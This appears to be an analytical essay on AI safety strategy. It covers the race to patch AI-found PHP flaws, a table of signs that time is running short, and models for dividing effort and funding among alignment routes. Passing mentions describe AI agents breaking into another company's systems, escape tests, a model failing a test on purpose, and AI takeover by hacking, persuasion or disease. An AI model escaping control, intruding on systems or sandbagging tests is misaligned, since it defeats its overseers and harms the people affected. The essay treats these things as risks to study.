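In October 2026 defenders had to race attackers to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, even though defenders had found both flaws first. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but those bugs went unfixed because they didn't seem exploitable, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). In August 2026 the security firm Calif found the first critical flaw with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Wiz team independently found both flaws a few weeks later,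 also with AI, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026).

Details of the flaws leaked before the planned announcement. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before PHP released its patches, and that mass activity began soon after the release. British and European agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. Some attacks succeeded, but Whittaker judged at the end of October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

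Calif used only generally available models, and it considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model. So keeping the most powerful models from the public wouldn't have prevented this race.

A simple model shows why the speed of repairs matters. Suppose attackers take an average of $m$ months to find a flaw for themselves, with the same chance of success at every moment, and defenders take $t$ months to fix it everywhere. The chance that defenders fix all $n$ flaws first is

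$$P(\text{all fixed first}) = e^{-nt/m}.$$

If $m$ is four months and $t$ is two months, defenders win the race for a single flaw 61% of the time, but they win ten races out of ten less than 1% of the time. If they fix each flaw in two weeks, the figures rise to about 88% and 29%. Epoch AI similarly concluded that people would have to patch software much faster if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available.

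*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exponential rise in newly disclosed security flaws, which Lambert expects to take a long time to level off. He thinks reports of overstretched emergency teams suggest that the system is working, since more people are repairing the internet.

The response to the PHP flaws resembled Christiano's picture more than Yudkowsky's. Auditors, software maintainers, government agencies and website owners each did something modest, and together they seem to have prevented a disaster. But they were defending against people exploiting two known flaws, and they could take a website offline until it was safe. A superintelligence could attack in ways nobody had thought to prepare for.

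Brockman hopes that AI will eventually favour defenders. OpenAI is starting to train models to write extremely secure code, and AI's skill at mathematics could help prove that programs are free of certain flaws. More secure software would lengthen the time between useful AI and dangerous AI if an AI had to hack its way to power, but it would do little against one that could get what it needed by persuading people or designing a disease.

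### Signs that the window is closing

A nearly successful takeover attempt would show that little time was left, but people would need to act before then. Weaker signs could come earlier, and some have already partly appeared in 2026.

| Observation | What it would suggest | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents escape and people can't remove them | AIs can keep operating against their makers' wishes | OpenAI's agents broke into another company's live systems |
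| AI-assisted attacks do widespread damage before fixes arrive | Defences are no longer keeping up | Attacks on PHP began before the patches, but defenders largely averted mass hacks |
| Open-weight models catch up much faster | Defenders have less time to prepare for each new ability | AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July and says it has broadly held |
| AIs complete even the hardest new attack simulations | Tests no longer show how much room is left | Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest one |

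People could also waste the time between useful AI and dangerous AI. Companies could show whether this is happening by reporting how much of their agents' work goes to safety research and how much to capabilities research.

Developers could test for the end of the window more directly by telling a model to defeat its safeguards inside a sealed copy of the company's systems. If the model failed all 300 independent attempts, they could be 95% confident that its chance of success was below about 1% per attempt. But if a company ran 100,000 agents and all of them tried to escape, a 1% chance would still mean about 1,000 escapes. A misaligned model might also fail the test on purpose.

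Tests also go out of date quickly. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, it increases almost 2.5-fold in six months. Even if a model falls well short of escaping in one test, its successor could escape before the next test.

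## How to divide effort between direct and indirect work

A researcher choosing a job, or a donor with a million dollars, has to decide where one more year of work or one more dollar would help most, given what everyone else is already doing. They don't have to decide which route is best overall, and extra effort may help most on a route that is less likely to succeed.

### Whether one route is enough

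Suppose direct work has a 20% chance of succeeding and an indirect route has a 10% chance, and that the two chances are independent. If either success would be enough to prevent catastrophe, the routes are substitutes. If people need both, the routes are complements. With $d$ for the chance that direct work succeeds and $i$ for the chance that the indirect route does, the overall chance of success is

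$$P_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-d)(1-i) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{both}} = d \times i.$$

| | Either route is enough | People need both |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of success | 28% | 2% |
| Gain from one more point on direct work | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Gain from one more point on the indirect route | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |

If either route is enough on its own, extra progress on one matters only when the other fails. The indirect route fails more often, so direct work is the better choice. If both routes are necessary, extra progress on one matters only when the other succeeds, so indirect work is the better choice.

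For most pairs of routes, nobody knows which column is right. On these figures, someone who thinks the two columns are equally likely to be right should be indifferent between direct and indirect work, since an extra point on either route adds half a point on average. The choice also depends on how much effort a point takes. If either route is enough, indirect work is the better choice once a point on it takes about 11% less effort than a point on the direct route. If people need both routes, direct work is better only if a point on it takes less than half as much effort as a point on the indirect route.

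A permanent ban on superintelligence would be a substitute for a technical solution. A safer AI design and a law that stops companies from building more dangerous ones are closer to complements. Automated alignment research and theoretical work by humans could be substitutes or complements, depending on whether people need better theory to judge whether the AIs' answers are right.

Many plans work only if every step succeeds. For example, a halt to AI development might need an agreement (80% likely), working enforcement (50%) and a research programme that uses the time well (10%). The plan would then have a 4% chance of success. Raising the chance of an agreement by one percentage point would add 0.05 points to that total, compared with 0.08 for enforcement and 0.4 for research. So people who favour an indirect route may help it most by doing direct research, if that is its weakest step.

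The assumption of independence favours spreading effort. If the indirect route would succeed only in cases where direct work would also succeed, having both gives a 20% chance of success, rather than the 28% under independence. Improving the indirect route would then help only if it made that route succeed in some cases where direct work would fail.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The effort needed to gain an extra point depends on how hard each problem is, which people may not know even to within a factor of ten. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed treating such a problem as one that is solved completely once total effort reaches a fixed threshold, with no partial success before then. Someone who has no idea where the threshold lies should treat each doubling of total effort as about equally likely to reach it. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years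 is then about as likely to solve the problem as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but takes a hundredth of the additional effort.

If people have already spent $z$ units of effort without success, and the problem could need at most $y$, the chance that one more unit solves it is roughly

$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/z)}.$$

Suppose two routes could each need up to 100,000 researcher-years, and the first has already had 1,000 while the second has had 50. An extra year has about a 0.02% chance of completing the first and a 0.26% chance of completing the second, so it is about 12 times as valuable on the second. The upper limit is a guess, but raising it to a million researcher-years for the second route would lower the chance only from 0.26% to 0.20%.

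The formula assumes that enough effort would eventually succeed. If the neglected route has only a 10% chance of being workable, its advantage falls from 12 times to 1.2 times. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* describes two kinds of problem where neglect is no reason to start work: those that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and those that can't be solved soon, like sending people to other stars. Benson-Tilsen compares alignment to reaching the moon from ancient Greece, which would put it in the second group. If he is right, the small number of people working on the core problem is a weak reason to join them.

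Cotton-Barratt also extends the formula to money. He estimated that the world spent $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there was an even chance of success by the time total effort had grown a hundredfold. These figures give an expected benefit of about $22 for each extra dollar. Nobody can put a similar dollar value on avoiding an AI catastrophe, but a donor comparing two ways to avoid one doesn't need that value, because the benefit is the same for both and cancels out.

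His formula works less well if part of the job needs a known minimum amount of time or money, as in germline engineering, where children take years to grow up however much is spent. It may also underestimate the returns in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. In mature fields the first-rate group grew with the logarithm of the total, but in new ones it grew with the square root, so quadrupling the field doubled the number of first-rate people. If work on AI tools for better reasoning follows the second pattern, it can absorb many more people before returns fall sharply. However, the number of good contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

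Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case in which lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude and researchers can tell roughly which are best. They pursue those first, and their later work adds so little that total progress never passes a fixed limit.

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that a problem can attract a lot of effort while one of its possible solutions gets almost none. The figures for "AI safety" as a whole are therefore a poor guide to how valuable another person would be working on corrigibility or on inspection systems for a treaty.

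### Easy, medium and hard cases

Which routes help depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Carlsmith advises people to look for whatever most improves civilisation's overall odds, even if it does nothing in the worst case. The invented civilisation described at the start survives 95% of the time if alignment is easy, 50% if it is moderately hard and 5% if it is very hard. Three projects would raise those chances by different amounts. The last two columns show the overall gain for an optimist, who gives the three cases probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and for a pessimist, who gives them 10%, 30% and 60%.

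| Project | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gain for the optimist | Gain for the pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tests and monitoring | +3 | +15 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Theory of the core problem | 0 | +3 | +8 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Ability to pause development | +1 | +8 | +10 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

Suppose a donor can pay for two projects and their benefits add up. The optimist would choose testing and the ability to pause, for a gain of 10.9 points. The pessimist would choose theory and the ability to pause, for a gain of 14.2 points. Both would pay for the ability to pause because it helps in all three cases, although the optimist would choose testing if limited to one project.

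A donor who doesn't know whether to believe the optimist or the pessimist can compare how much each mistake would lose. Choosing theory over testing loses 3.5 points if the optimist is right, while choosing testing over theory loses only 0.9 if the pessimist is right. The donor should therefore choose testing unless they are about 80% sure the pessimist is right. A donor who considered only the hard case would always choose theory, because it adds eight points there and testing adds none.

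The result depends on invented gains. If theory added 20 points in the hard case instead of eight, the optimist would value it at 4.9 points, almost as much as testing. Soares and his critics disagree partly about how much theory would help in the hard case, which no experiment has measured.

Planning only for the worst case can also lead to harmful policies. Carlsmith imagines a breakthrough that lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence, in a world where any such AI could easily take over. People who planned mainly for that case might support a highly coercive and centralised world government, which would be dangerous in the many cases where it wasn't needed.

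### Early work and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in July 2014 that the value of work on existential risk depends heavily on when people do it. Distant dangers are hard to see clearly. A researcher who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that someone else would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

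Other work is worth more if people do it early. Correcting a field's direction helps more before the field has gone far the wrong way, and training helps more when someone has a whole career to use it. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement through recruitment could produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended giving more of the next decade to steering and capacity-building, and leaving most research on specific risks for later decades.

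Ord gives two reasons to do some direct research early. The first is that some problems need a long succession of steps. He is unsure how early such work has to begin, but notes that examples from business suggest a couple of years at most, much less than the 25 years in Soares's hypothetical example. The second reason, which he credits to Cotton-Barratt in a postscript, is that if the danger comes sooner than expected, less research will exist by then, so each additional piece will matter more.

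Ord's schedule relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then about 25 years away. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, was planning for a much shorter period. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says many experts now think transformative AI might arrive within the next few years.

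A simple calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose someone who spends a year recruiting brings in $r$ researchers who would otherwise have done something else, and each new researcher needs $t$ years of training. If $N$ years remain, a year of recruiting produces more research than a year of doing research when

$$r\,(N - 1 - t) > 1.$$

If two years of recruiting add one researcher, who then needs two years of training, a year of recruiting yields more research than a year of direct work when more than five years remain. With 25 years left, as Ord assumed, a year of recruiting would yield 11 years of research. With four years left, it would yield only six months, or 18 months if the recruits needed no training. An organisation that expects dangerous AI by 2030 should therefore look for experienced engineers and policymakers before students.

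2026 is therefore late if timelines are short and still fairly early if they are long. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem than it was in 2014, because researchers can now study misbehaviour in capable AI agents. But AI may soon do some research cheaply, which is a new reason to put that research off. Forethought suggests that people leave such work until then and meanwhile prepare for automation, for instance by collecting examples of good research and writing down how they do it. This is good advice for tasks whose results people can check. It is riskier for working out how to recognise a sound alignment proposal, because people will need that knowledge as soon as AIs begin to produce proposals.

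One team at Coefficient Giving works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the others divide the work by subject and hedge across different timelines. Coefficient Giving also still funds growth, including $50 million over two years for Kairos, which helps people enter AI safety and supports university groups. It reasons that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

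### People and money

In September 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical safety at known AI safety organisations, and about 500 worked on governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. The 2025 count is probably too low for technical work, because it left out many Chinese groups and academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. It may be too high for governance, because some of the institutes it included mostly study other questions. If the number of technical staff kept growing at its earlier rate of 21% a year, it would have reached about 725 by September 2026.

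Few of the technical staff work on aligning superintelligence. In June 2026 Nguyen and Barnett, in *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, could name as working directly on it only ARC, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. One commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, if you include those who study how training generalises or how to oversee models. Another noted that the post didn't specify whether "alignment" meant finding methods that work at any level of ability or just for the first superintelligent systems, a goal that could be much easier. People who accept the looser standard will see the direct route as far less neglected.

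Publications follow a similar pattern. Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, according to an automated classification of their abstracts. Of these, 657 were on interpretability, 27 on the mathematical foundations of agency, and 26 on policy and governance, though researchers in that last field mostly publish elsewhere.

AI companies also employ safety researchers, though apparently not many. Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

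Funding for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people working on it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
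| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The total rises from about $566 million to $1.85 billion. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and many figures are Manifund's best guesses. The list doesn't separate technical work from governance. Coefficient Giving says its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

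Individual grants give some idea of how the money is divided. Coefficient Giving's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation in which Irving will lead rigorous alignment research. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, that would pay for 320 researcher-years, many times the annual total for the theoretical programmes counted in 2025. A route can therefore stop being neglected within a year. The Corrigibility Research Fund, by contrast, had paid out about $207,000 in grants and prizes by the end of September 2026. Its first round funded eight of more than 100 applicants.

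Nobody seems to have counted the people or money in epistemic work. According to undated workshop notes on the website of Manifold, which runs prediction markets, the field lacks founders and projects ready to start more than it lacks money. Manifold is due to receive $275,000 from a group of AI safety funders. Forethought suggests that 30% of the existential-risk field focus on useful AI tools, which would be about 330 of the 1,100 people counted in 2025. Human enhancement gets still less from these funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give between $2 million and $4 million in a 2026 round on human self-enhancement and empowerment.

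People now seem scarcer than money in much of the field. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is what most limits its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That post is a job advertisement, so the figure may be optimistic, but it fits the rest of the evidence. A donor with $100,000 may do the most good by funding small projects that a large funder has no time to examine. An experienced person should probably think harder about where to work than where to donate.

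The counts of people and money are the only inputs to these decisions that anyone has measured, and they are rough. The chance that each route works, the years remaining, the likelihood that a problem is hard and the amount each project would help are all guesses. Misjudging the most effort a problem could need by a factor of ten changes the value of a neglected route by about a quarter, but misjudging whether two routes are substitutes can reverse their ranking.

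### One person's choice

Averages across a field are a poor guide for an individual. *Against neglectedness* argues that the usual method of comparing causes gives too much weight to how few people work on each one and too little to the traits of the person choosing. In the earlier example, a year of average work was 12 times as valuable on the neglected route. But a skilled negotiator who would be only a twentieth as productive at mathematics as at negotiation should still stay in politics.

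People can test their fit fairly cheaply. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. A few months on a small project may show whether someone can make any progress on questions that nobody has formulated well, though it won't show whether they could solve the core problem.

The routes also differ in how quickly people can tell that a route is failing. An engineer who changes a model's training can measure the result within days. Christiano expects to know within about a year if ARC's approach is going to fail. A campaigner may wait several years for a law, and someone working on germline engineering may wait decades to see what the children can do. Fast feedback helps people correct their mistakes, but it can draw them towards whatever is easy to measure.

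Even clear failures can be hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches without knowing how good they are or how hard the problem is. A failure could mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard.

Suppose a researcher begins with even odds that an approach is sound. If a sound approach has a 20% chance of succeeding each year, five years of failure should lower the researcher's confidence to about 25%. If the problem is so hard that even a sound approach has only a 5% chance each year, confidence should fall only to about 44%. In Wu's model, the solver therefore alternates between new approaches and ones they had earlier abandoned. This gives the alignment field a reason to keep good records of failed programmes and let a few people return to them, since a few failures are weak evidence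 against an approach when the problem is thought to be very hard.

### When hope in one route weakens another

People may work less on a problem if they believe someone else is about to solve it or make a solution unnecessary. Nguyen and Barnett wrote their post after meeting someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working directly on superintelligent alignment. If many people believe this, each can leave the core problem to others, and the field can end up without the plan A that Soares wanted.

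Funders can react in the same way. Cotton-Barratt assumes that one donor's decision doesn't affect what others give. He believes this is approximately correct, but says a grant might attract other donors by showing that an area is worthwhile, or lead them to give less because the best opportunities are already funded.

How much this matters again depends on whether the routes are substitutes. Suppose direct work has a 20% chance of success, and good news raises the indirect route's chance from 10% to 15% but makes people relax and do less direct work. If either route is enough, the news still helps overall as long as direct work's chance stays above about 15.3%. If success requires both, that chance can fall to about 13.3% before the news does net harm.

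Wei Dai argues that solving visible problems can bring deployment forward. This is a more serious version of the same worry, because it means a company becomes less cautious. An organisation that wants automated alignment research to succeed can reduce the danger by stating in advance which results would make it give up on the plan, and by supporting work on a pause in case it does.

There is little sign that hope for one approach has reduced funding for others. In 2026, funders increased their spending on alignment research, policy and fieldbuilding at the same time. But political attention doesn't grow with philanthropic budgets. A government that expects AI systems to solve alignment has less reason to begin difficult negotiations over a halt, and if the AIs fail, it may have only months left to negotiate.
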